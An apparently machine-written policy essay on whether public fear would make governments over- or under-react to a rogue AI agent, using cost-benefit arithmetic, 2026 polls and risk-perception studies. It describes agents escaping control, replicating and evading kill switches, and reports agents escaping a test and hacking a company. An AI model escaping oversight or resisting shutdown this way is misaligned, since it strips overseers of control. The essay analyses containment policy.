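# Whether public fear of AI would lead to too strong or too weak a response to rogue AI agents

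## What counts as too much or too little response to a rogue AI agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by acting on computers. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses each step. The program carries out the step, for example by running code, logging in to a service or sending a message, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. A rogue agent is an AI system that acts outside its developers' or operators' control and against their instructions, whether or not it copies itself.

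Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) uses "rogue AI" for any system that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans did not intend. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a "potentially rogue AI" much more narrowly, as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. An agent that breaks into one company's servers and could do nothing worse meets only the Axios definition. That definition suits a question about responses better, because officials have to decide what to do before they know how much harm the agent can do.

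If a rogue AI agent escaped and began to spread, public fear might push governments and companies into measures that did more damage than the agent would have done. Or, despite that fear, the response might come too late and achieve too little. Politicians were already asking for action in the summer of 2026. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, from the office of US Representative Ted Lieu (2026), pointed to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

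The available responses differ widely in how disruptive they are. Among the least disruptive, a developer suspends the accounts the agent is using, cancels its passwords and stops the process. A developer can also withdraw a model from all its customers, which stops every copy that depends on the company's own servers but not a copy of the model's files running elsewhere. Cloud companies can wipe machines. A government can order a data centre to close or cut a network off from the rest of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three of the most disruptive options, for the case of a globally distributed rogue AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. They were a shutdown of the global internet, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that disables electronics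 over a wide area) and the release of specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Kill switches, which AI companies are now building, ought to be among the less disruptive measures, though Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### Why people expect one error or the other

The argument for expecting under-response is that the losses containment causes are easier to see than the harm it prevents. The losses are immediate, and the people affected know it: customers lose a service, a company loses revenue, a minister has to explain why a hospital's booking system went down. The prevented harm never happens, so nobody can point to it. An official who acts early therefore takes the blame for the losses and gets little credit for the benefit. Moshe Maor's *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* (2019) argues that elected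 leaders sometimes underreact on purpose to avoid blame, and that this may lead them to overreact deliberately later. If so, both errors can occur in one episode, and forecasts need to specify timing as well as direction.

The argument for expecting over-response is based on dread risks, which people feel to be uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on them, such as a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2008) that when a frightening danger is also unlikely, people often exaggerate the benefit of measures against it, which leads to damaging overreactions in politics and private life. They attribute this to probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. They expect probability neglect to produce action bias,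 a preference for doing something visible over waiting, even when waiting is better.

The over-response thesis is about improbable dangers, which limits what it can prove here. If a rogue agent had a substantial chance of doing great harm, a frightened public and a careful analyst would want much the same response, and strong measures would not be an error. So the thesis needs two premises: that a rogue agent frightens people in a way that makes them neglect probability, and that the danger is smaller than they fear. The experiments on probability neglect bear on the first.

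Public fear affects the response only if it reaches the people who decide. That depends partly on salience, which is how much an issue weighs in people's votes and choices, as distinct from how worried they say they are. A voter may tell a pollster that AI terrifies her and then choose a candidate because of rents. If salience is low, the response can be too weak even when fear is widespread, so a poll showing alarm is not much evidence by itself of how strong the response will be.

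### The test

Maor's *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (2019) defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes objective or perceived social costs without producing objective or perceived benefits that offset them. His *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction* (2014) defines policy underreaction as a systematically slow or insufficient response by policymakers to increased risk or opportunity, or no response at all.

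The word "perceived" makes it hard to judge whether a real response is an overreaction. Maor accepts that overreaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, which is reasonable for explaining why leaders find it politically attractive. The definition is harder to use for a forecaster who needs a yes or a no, because the firms that lost money in a data-centre shutdown could see it as an overreaction while everyone else sees it as sound policy. Underreaction is also hard to score, because a response is "insufficient" only compared with a better one, and the definition doesn't specify how much the better one may cost.

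The remedy is to fix both errors to expected costs and benefits. Over-response means measures whose cost exceeds the harm they could reasonably have been expected to prevent. Under-response means forgoing or delaying measures whose expected benefit exceeded their cost. In both cases the standard is what was known at the time. Written as a formula, a measure is worth taking when

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance of serious harm if nobody takes the measure, e is the share of that harm the measure prevents, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the measure. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, the chance of harm above which a protective measure is worth its cost: C divided by (e × H).

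In an invented example, a government can order several large cloud companies to take part of their systems offline for a week while engineers search for copies of a rogue agent. The order costs $2 billion in lost business. The worst-case damage from the agent is $500 billion, and the order would prevent half of it. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 0.8%.

Two officials could agree on all of these figures except p. One thinks the chance of serious harm is 0.01%, so to her the order buys an expected $25 million of safety for $2 billion, eighty times what it is worth. The other thinks the chance is 5%, which makes the expected safety worth $12.5 billion, and refusing the order would forgo more than $10 billion in net benefit. She could accuse him of panic and he could accuse her of negligence, and each accusation would follow from the accuser's own estimate. An outsider can't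 tell from the arithmetic which of them is wrong. That depends on what probability the evidence supported at the time, and for a kind of event with almost no track record, the evidence may support a very wide range.

The other terms can change the answer just as much. If the agent can evade most of the search, so that the order prevents only 5% of the harm instead of half, the break-even probability rises to 8% and even the worried official should vote against it. If the harm at stake is $10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.04%. The sceptical official still votes no, but a colleague who puts the chance at 0.1%, and who had also been voting no, now votes yes.

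Officials also have to apply the formula to each measure separately. Suppose the government adds a second order that closes every data centre in the region, costs $40 billion and prevents a further 20% of the harm. For an official who puts p at 15%, the two orders together have an expected benefit of $52.5 billion and cost $42 billion, but the second order alone has an expected benefit of only $15 billion. A package can therefore look proportionate even though most of its cost is over-response. Checking measures separately can also show that a package leaves out something cheap that would be worth adding.

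The formula simplifies by treating a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $5 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, particularly if a country might not recover from the loss. A government that goes somewhat beyond the break-even point may just be insuring itself, so only a response far beyond that point should count as too much.

### Strong measures against the wrong thing

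A large, quick response is misdirected when e is close to zero, meaning that it does little about the threat that prompted it. If the $2 billion order in the example prevented only 1% of the harm, because the agent had already moved to machines outside the country, the break-even probability would be 40%.

A misdirected response deserves its own name because people arguing about whether a response is too strong or too weak tend to miss it. A misdirected measure usually fails the test, so it is a form of over-response. If it also takes the money, staff and political attention that a useful measure needed, the government has under-responded too.

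*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Across four sessions, participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or somebody else. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against a foreign state while the agent went on spreading. A few role-playing sessions cannot show how often a real government would guess wrong, but they do show that blame can drive the choice of response, and that participants wanted to settle who was to blame before they chose.

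### Where the probability comes from

Because the right response depends so much on p, it matters how officials estimate it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for dangers that have never occurred. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters or people with similar skills estimates how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. The method is modelled on an exercise the US government runs for terrorism insurance, in which insurers have to estimate their losses from, for instance, an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium downwind.

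Carpenter and colleagues' model distinguishes two ways of getting the estimate wrong. Expected loss in the model is the frequency of a type of event multiplied by its average severity, which corresponds to p × H in the test. An analyst who never deliberately tries to imagine new disasters will notice each imaginable one only with some probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the expected loss. If π is 0.2 and the imaginable disasters carry an expected loss of $4 billion a year, the analyst's estimate averages $0.8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues connect this to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. An official who has only seen rogue agents do modest damage is at risk of making this mistake.

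The opposite mistake is hyperanxiety, in which a regulator or insurer dramatically overestimates the likelihood or severity of a red line event. A red line event is one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay the adoption of AI. In the model, a single inflated scenario can push the total estimate over the regulator's threshold. This is more likely early on, when only a few scenarios exist and each new one has a large effect on the total. A government facing its first serious rogue agent would be in that position.

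Carpenter and colleagues' safeguard is to have writers imagine the calamities and underwriters separately estimate their probability. The writers can be as lurid as they like because the underwriters are independent and can give a horrifying story a probability close to zero. That seems sensible as institutional design, but the formal result assumes that the underwriters' errors about frequency get smaller as the imagined calamity gets larger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe the opposite pattern in ordinary people, who exaggerate fearsome, high-consequence risks. Underwriters may well be better at this than the public, but somebody would have to run the exercise on AI scenarios to find out.

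They also warn that a planning exercise that ends with the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule, and that anyone who includes the worst scenario must also consider how people would fight back. This applies directly to rogue agents, and it corresponds to a known way of breaking the cost-benefit test. If H, the harm, is set at infinity, every measure passes at any probability above zero, including an electromagnetic pulse in response to a stolen password. H therefore has to be a finite estimate of the harm that would remain after ordinary defences had taken effect.

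However, policymakers could estimate the risk correctly and still respond wrongly. Maor's article on underreaction allows for policymakers who accurately estimate a growing risk but respond too little because something inside or outside their organisation holds the existing policy in place. Similarly, the framework in his earlier *Policy overreaction* (2012) covers "too much" and "too soon" policies that follow from accurate information as well as from overestimates.

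### What delay costs and what waiting teaches

Everything so far treats the decision as a single choice on a single day. A spreading agent changes that. Software copies easily, and Bengio points out that an AI system on one computer could replicate itself on any number of others to which it has access. Suppose, again as an invention, that the number of copies doubles every week and the cost of containing them grows in proportion. Then four weeks' delay multiplies the cost by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. Keeping the harm at $500 billion and the measure half effective, the earlier example develops like this:

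| Weeks of delay | Cost of containment | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 billion | 0.8% |
| 1 | $4 billion | 1.6% |
| 2 | $8 billion | 3.2% |
| 3 | $16 billion | 6.4% |
| 4 | $32 billion | 12.8% |

The official who put the chance of harm at 5% should act at once, and if he has not, he should still act after two weeks. By the third week containment costs more than the $12.5 billion it is worth to him, so he should refuse. An observer who arrived then would see him correctly refuse and might conclude that nobody had erred, but the under-response happened earlier, when containment cost less than it was worth.

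Delay can also reduce e. Many participants in Smith and colleagues' exercise thought an effective response to a rogue agent might be nearly impossible, because the agent in the scenario had already spread so widely across computer systems. But the number of copies may not double every week, because copies of a large model need powerful hardware, which is scarce and which its owners tend to watch. Cost may also grow more slowly than the number of copies, for example if one software patch shuts out all of them.

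Waiting also has value because investigators can learn how dangerous the agent is. Suppose officials think it equally likely that the agent is dangerous (p is 5%) or nearly harmless (p is 0.01%), and that one week of forensic work will tell them which, with no damage done in the meantime. If they act today, the expected benefit is about $6.3 billion and the cost is $2 billion, for a net gain of about $4.3 billion. If they wait a week, the cost rises to $4 billion, but they pay it only if the agent turns out to be dangerous. The expected net gain is then $4.25 billion, almost the same as acting today. Two weeks of investigation would cut the gain to $2.25 billion, which is clearly worse than acting today.

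The result depends on how suspicious the officials were to begin with. If they thought there was a 10% chance the agent was the dangerous kind, acting today would lose about $0.7 billion on average, while waiting a week and then deciding would gain $0.85 billion. Acting at once would then be a case of Maor's "too soon". Someone who says "wait for more information" may therefore be giving good advice or making an excuse, and the way to tell is to ask what the information is, when it will arrive and how fast the agent is growing.

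Cheap measures can give officials time to investigate. If the officials who think the two possibilities equally likely first suspend the agent's known accounts for $50 million, the doubling time rises from one week to two. A week's investigation then raises the cost of containment only to about $2.8 billion, and waiting becomes the better choice, with an expected gain of about $4.8 billion after paying for the suspensions. This is the main reason to judge a response as a sequence of steps. A government that suspends accounts within hours but takes a week to decide about data centres may be responding correctly, even if it looks timid.

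### What the outcome can and cannot prove

A quiet month after a strong response is weak evidence for the claim critics will then make, that the danger was imaginary. If the worried official was right that the chance of harm was 5%, and the $2 billion order halved it, there was still a 97.5% chance that no harm would occur. If the sceptical official was right, that chance was more than 99.99%. An observer who began by giving each official's estimate a 50% chance of being right should therefore still give the worried official's about 49% after the quiet month.

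Harm is far more informative, because it is 500 times more likely on the worried official's estimate than on the sceptic's. If it happens, the same observer should become nearly certain that the danger was real. That still would not show that the sceptic under-responded, because she should be judged on what she had reason to believe when she decided, and unlikely events sometimes happen even when the evidence was good. Christoph Meyer's *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy* criticises research on foreign threats in general because scholars often use hindsight to identify cases of over- and under-reaction.

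The agent's own traces, which show what systems it tried to enter, how many copies it made, and whether it kept going after the first attempt to stop it, are better evidence. The traces bear directly on p, and investigators can recover them whether or not anyone was harmed. If an agent reached a power company's control system and stopped there for no reason anyone could find, the month would still have been quiet, but the officials who spent $2 billion looking for it could justify the search to their critics.

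## What the public fears about AI and how much that fear weighs

A poll showing that most people fear AI doesn't show what they would want a government to do about an escaped agent. To predict that from polls, a forecaster has to separate how worried people are, what they think AI will do, how much the issue matters to them compared with others, and whether they would support a specific costly measure, such as closing data centres for a week.

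A nurse who tells a pollster that she is very concerned about AI may be thinking of layoffs at her hospital. She may vote based on petrol prices, and she may be furious if officials take the hospital's booking system offline to hunt for a rogue agent, but the headline about the poll will mention only her concern.

### How worried Americans are

Of the several polls of Americans in September and October 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, produced the most quoted result. It found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and headlines reported the total of 73%. The wording makes agreement easy, because someone who puts the chance of such a disaster at one in two hundred could sensibly be "somewhat concerned" that it could potentially happen.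 The 73% is therefore not evidence that people neglect probability.

Politico's pollsters came closer to asking for a probability in a September survey of more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About 17% were almost certain that it could, and 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. A "moderate" chance might mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another. Some people in the industry give estimates in that range. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. He may be wrong, but it would be odd to treat the public's "moderate" as proof of panic when specialists give figures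 like his.

These answers concern the fate of humanity over an unstated period, while the p in the cost-benefit test concerns one particular agent. A person could think AI will very likely lead to catastrophe some day and still be right to think that an agent stuck on one company's servers is close to harmless.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported by The Straits Times, ended on 20 September and had a margin of error of 3 points. In it, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. But when asked about AI's current impact on society, 39% called it negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or gave no answer. Many more Americans expect AI to do damage than think it already does. That probably makes their views easier to change, since an actual incident would be the first direct evidence many of them had.

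*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The poll found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

### What they think AI will do

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Most of the rest had no opinion. In a CBS News poll two weeks earlier, described in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do so.

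Together, the two polls suggest that many people fear rogue AI agents but most fear something else more. The Quinnipiac question understates how common the fear of rogue agents is, because respondents who have both fears can choose only one.

The order of these fears could affect the response. People who mainly fear misuse will look for a culprit when something goes wrong, and when an agent has escaped by itself, the obvious culprit is its developer. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Punishing a developer might make the next escape less likely, but it does nothing about copies already running on other people's machines, so public anger could misdirect the response even without panic. This is a guess based on two poll questions, and it would take a real case to confirm it.

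Worry about jobs competes with other fears about AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce. One respondent, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*. A pollster would count him as worried about AI for either reason, but a politician who wanted his vote would do better to address the threat to his job.

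Keeping AI under human control is also a goal that almost nobody opposes. Pollsters who let respondents call every goal important learn little about which one people would give up. About half of the same respondents gave high importance to technological innovation and slightly fewer to competing with China, and strict control might well hinder both goals.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 moved opinion

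According to The Straits Times, OpenAI revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. If frightening events raise fear, polls that repeat a question should show a jump between spring and autumn.

Quinnipiac has the most useful polling series. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). By the end of September the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The large rise came before the summer's incidents became public.

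The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly was also similar across three polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February. It was 65% in a poll for The Economist around the end of May, according to YouGov (2026), and 64% in the AP-NORC poll in October. These results are not a proper trend because the pollsters offered different answer options, including "not sure" in Pew's poll, which 16% chose. But a large shock to public opinion would probably have been visible despite the differences in method.

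Other polls show small signs of movement. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw a negative impact on society from AI rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but that change could easily be sampling error. Gallup (2026) found in its yearly survey that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The drop ended two years of gradual improvement but left trust above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

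One explanation is that people already expected AI agents to escape, since films have shown this for decades, so they learned nothing new from real escapes. Another is that questions about AI in daily life don't measure fear of rogue agents, because someone can become much more afraid of them without changing her mind about whether AI helps her at work. Repeating a question about agents acting on their own would help distinguish between these explanations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions on AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to about the same number between 16 June and 19 July, so a third round would at least give a cleaner before-and-after comparison than results from different pollsters.

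The gap between the parties may have changed more than the overall share of people who think AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll. These are again different pollsters, but a drop of that size among Republicans would make sense because President Trump argued publicly against slowing AI down between the two polls. In Politico's survey, the parties differed less about the danger than about the remedy. Among Kamala Harris voters, 70% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and 58% wanted a pause, compared with 60% and 44% of Trump voters. If that pattern lasts, a rogue agent could frighten both parties and still divide them over what to do.

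### How much AI weighed in the November vote

Few senior congressional staff expected AI to matter much in the midterm elections. In a survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of them named inflation among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, and 6% named AI or data centres.

In a November 2026 exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cited the figure, along with local votes to restrict data centres, as a sign of pressure on lawmakers who already had kill-switch bills waiting. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that voters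 appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

News organisations disagreed about what voters had been asked. The Free Press Journal described the topic as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) described it as "AI data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported 23% "crucial" and 33% "major", which add up to the same 56%, as answers about data centres alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026), drawing on the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, reported that about a quarter called "AI" crucial. These are almost certainly four descriptions of one question and should not be counted as separate polls that agree, because the polling firm SSRS ran the exit poll for a consortium that included the major television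 networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*.

When a question combines AI with data centres, voters can answer "crucial" for very different reasons. A farmer may fear for his water supply, a programmer may fear for her job, and someone else may fear rogue agents. A county official who wants the tax revenue from a data centre, and voted for the candidate who promised one, can also answer "crucial", because the question measures how much the issue mattered but not which side the voter took.

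There is some evidence on why people oppose data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August poll of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Broad distrust of AI and its industry came up in 13% of answers, and the article's example is a call for better regulation and more proof of safety before AI is used on a massive scale. CBS News reports that in the exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But that association can't show which attitude, if either, decided anybody's vote.

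If all of the 23% who answered "crucial" had AI itself in mind, and they divided between fear of people and fear of agents as Quinnipiac's respondents did, then harm by autonomous agents was a crucial concern for roughly 8% of voters (0.23 × 0.33) when they cast their ballots. The first assumption is generous. The second could err in either direction, because people who vote on AI may fear agents more or less than the average adult does. Eight per cent would still be enough to decide a close Senate race if they all voted the same way.

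The answer format also inflates salience, because voters could call every issue crucial. About nine in ten said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor. AI drops when pollsters make people rank their concerns. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters, cited by The Free Press Journal, found strong opposition to data centres but placed them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The contrast between worry and salience is clearest in the AP figures, where about six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter said it was crucial to their vote.

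Politicians who respond to elections act on what they believe voters care about, and after November they had reason to believe voters cared a good deal about AI. The 56% may therefore have made AI matter more politically, whatever the voters meant by it. The danger is that a legislator who reads it as fear of rogue agents might respond by limiting new data centres, which would not stop an agent running in existing ones.

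### What people say they would accept

Most Americans want AI development to go more slowly, and how many want it to stop depends on the choices the pollster offers.

| Poll | What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
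| Politico, September | Pausing development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Slowing development down | 47% |

Politico's 48% and Quinnipiac's 30% both measure support for something like a halt. A likely reason for the gap is that Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which nearly half of respondents chose. CBS News similarly summed up its own poll as showing that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. A forecaster who had only the Politico figure would overestimate support for drastic measures, because some people who choose a pause over carrying on would choose something milder if they could.

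Support for slowing down is also loosely held. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% supported a slowdown, 13% called it a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or did not answer. Major AI companies had themselves called for a slowdown, and more than two-thirds of respondents said they had followed reports of this. It takes little conviction to agree with the companies, the critics and the newspapers all at once, and it is hard to know how many of the 55% would keep their view if the companies changed theirs.

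The measures in all these questions would require no immediate sacrifice from the people polled. Safety standards cost developers money, and a slowdown would deprive the public of benefits that have not arrived yet. Containing a rogue agent might mean a week without online banking, cancelled hospital appointments or a higher electricity bill, and none of these pollsters asked whether people would accept that. Opposition to data centres doesn't show that they would, since most of the reasons people gave were about avoiding burdens on themselves.

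This gap matters because a measure works only while people tolerate it. The earlier example of a $2 billion, week-long order to cloud companies had a break-even probability of 0.8%. Suppose the public loses patience and the government lifts the order after three days. By then the order has cost about $0.86 billion, and it may have prevented only 10% of the possible $500 billion in harm, because engineers had not reached most of the copies. The break-even probability is then 0.86 ÷ (0.1 × 500), or about 1.7%, about twice the original figure. An official who expects this should use the higher figure when deciding whether to issue the order, and may be right to refuse one that would have been worthwhile with a more patient public.

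A pollster could fill much of this gap with one question. Respondents would read that an AI agent had escaped and was copying itself, and that officials proposed to shut down some online services, including banking, for a week. Half the sample would read that experts put the chance of serious harm at 1 in 100, and the other half that they put it at 1 in 10,000. The share who supported the shutdown would measure willingness to accept the disruption. If support were nearly as high at 1 in 10,000, that would be evidence that the probability neglect Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe applies to rogue AI. Varying the length of the shutdown would show how long a disruption people would accept.

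### What the numbers can and cannot predict

The polls are good evidence that the public would not block new requirements on AI companies. Only 9% of Quinnipiac's respondents opposed mandatory safety standards, and only 7% thought it unimportant for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. If the government failed to require incident reports or a tested way of shutting a model down, public opposition would probably not be the reason. Voters might give the issue low priority, or the president might disagree with them. In late September, after polls had recorded all these majorities, The Straits Times observed that little federal action had followed.

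The polls are poor evidence of how a frightened public would behave in the week an agent was spreading, because the people polled had read about escapes but lost nothing from them. In an emergency, the share of voters for whom AI is a salient issue could rise from a quarter to nearly all within a few days, and the large group with no firm opinion would quickly form one based on what officials, companies and the news told them. The polls don't support a confident forecast of over-response, which needs some reason to think the public would demand burdensome measures and then accept the burden. Nor do they support a confident forecast of under-response, which needs a reason to think the fear would stay as idle as it was in September.

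These surveys sampled only Americans, so their results don't extend to other countries. The response to a rogue agent on servers in Frankfurt or Singapore would depend partly on public opinion there, and Americans' distrust of AI companies may not be a good guide to it.

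## Whether a rogue agent has the features that provoke overreaction

Polls of how many people worry about AI don't show whether a particular danger will make people lose sight of how likely it is, which depends a good deal on the kind of danger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe that people overreact to some risks and virtually ignore others, and a rogue agent resembles both sorts. It is new, frightening and made by a company, which should provoke a strong reaction. But people can't see software, and because the agent acts by itself, they may have nobody to be angry at.

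### How strange and frightening AI seems

Researchers often compare hazards with the psychometric method, which the psychologist Paul Slovic helped to develop and explained in *Perception of risk* (1987). People rate each hazard on qualities such as whether anyone can control it, whether it kills, whether those exposed to it chose the risk, and whether it is new. The ratings usually fall along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when the harm seems uncontrollable, possibly fatal and imposed on many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, its effects take time to appear and even scientists don't seem to understand it. In an early study of thirty activities and technologies, nuclear power scored at or near the worst extreme on every undesirable quality.

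In theory, a rogue agent should have many of the features that provoke overreaction. Its victims never agreed to the risk, its developer has lost control of it, and specialists disagree about what it could do. Researchers tend to assume something similar about AI in general. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which links attitudes toward AI with worries about road safety, assumes rather than finds that AI is typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability.

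In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues had 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rate seven digital hazards, including malware, phishing, identity theft and generative AI (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Generative AI was the only one to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, yet the workers rated it and ordinary web browsing the two least risky of the seven. Malware and the theft of passwords and identities scored near the top of the riskiness scale, although their dread scores were only moderate.

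So the fact that a hazard rates high on dread and unfamiliarity doesn't mean that people think they are in much danger from it. For each of the seven hazards, workers who felt more dread also saw more risk, but unfamiliarity was only weakly related to perceived risk, and for some hazards the relationship wasn't significant. That counts against the idea that people will overreact to a rogue agent simply because it is new.

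Generative AI may have scored low on riskiness partly because people find it useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that research on several technologies has consistently found that people see the more useful ones as safer. An office worker who drafts letters with ChatGPT has a reason to think well of generative AI that doesn't apply to a program copying itself through her employer's network. Carbone and colleagues gave their participants ChatGPT and similar tools as examples, so their results are about those tools. People might see a rogue agent as being as risky as malware and as strange as generative AI. Adding rogue agents to the questionnaire as an eighth item would test this.

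The qualities that make up Slovic's dread dimension also don't always go together. In a study of how Americans perceived Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, ratings of fatality and catastrophe always went with dread, but ratings of uncontrollability and involuntary exposure formed a separate group for half of the subjects. A rogue agent by definition has only the last two of these qualities. An out-of-control agent that has only stolen passwords may therefore cause less dread than its description suggests, but dread could jump if the agent reached a hospital or a power grid.

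Novelty can even reduce alarm. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples of it, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that this can lead people to overreact to a risk or, when no example comes to mind, to neglect it. People easily recall floods and plane crashes, but a rogue agent has killed thousands of people only in fiction, and it is unclear how far fictional examples have the same effect as real ones.

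### Whether frightened people ignore probability

Probability neglect is the main reason to expect over-response. In a 2008 experiment on it, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked students at Harvard Law School for the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student saw one of four versions. The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and the question either just mentioned cancer or described it as gruesome and intensely painful. Students chose from a list of amounts from $0 to $800 or more.

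| Description of the cancer | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mean $241, median $100 | Mean $59, median $25 |
| Vivid | Mean $250, median $100 | Mean $212, median $200 |

With the plain description, students would pay about four times as much to remove a risk that was ten times larger, so they responded to the difference, though less than proportionally. With the vivid description, the average amount barely differed between the two risks, and the median was higher for the smaller one. Students' sensitivity to probability therefore depended on how the question described the harm.

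The averages imply very different prices for preventing one case of cancer. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, it takes 100,000 people paying $250 each, or $25 million, to remove one expected case. At 1 in 1,000,000, it takes a million people paying $212 each, or $212 million. The vivid description greatly increased what students would pay to remove the smaller risk but hardly changed what they would pay to remove the larger one. This is a small-scale version of the over-response that people worry about with rogue agents.

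The evidence is well known but thin, with only 13 to 20 students for each version, all from one law school. An earlier run at the University of Chicago gave the same pattern, with medians of $25 and $100 at the two risks for the plain description and $100 at both for the vivid one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser call that sample too small for firm conclusions.

In their other experiment, Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked students how much money they would demand to accept a painful but harmless electric shock, either for certain or with a 1% chance. A student whose price was below the experimenters' offer would actually go through with it. For a shock that day, the median price was $50 in both cases. For a shock a year later, it was $100 if the shock was certain and $50 if the chance was 1%, but the difference was not significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser had expected the long wait to make students more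 anxious and raise their prices, but the results did not support this.

Someone who wanted $50 for a certain shock should accept roughly 50 cents for a 1% chance of one. The average price for a certain shock was only about double the average for a 1% chance, though a few students named enormous amounts. This rules out a response anywhere near proportional to risk. It doesn't show that probability has no effect, because a test with only 12 to 23 students in each version can easily miss a real difference. An earlier experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, which inspired this one, is more informative because it included a comparison with money. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a shock, the median amounts were $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

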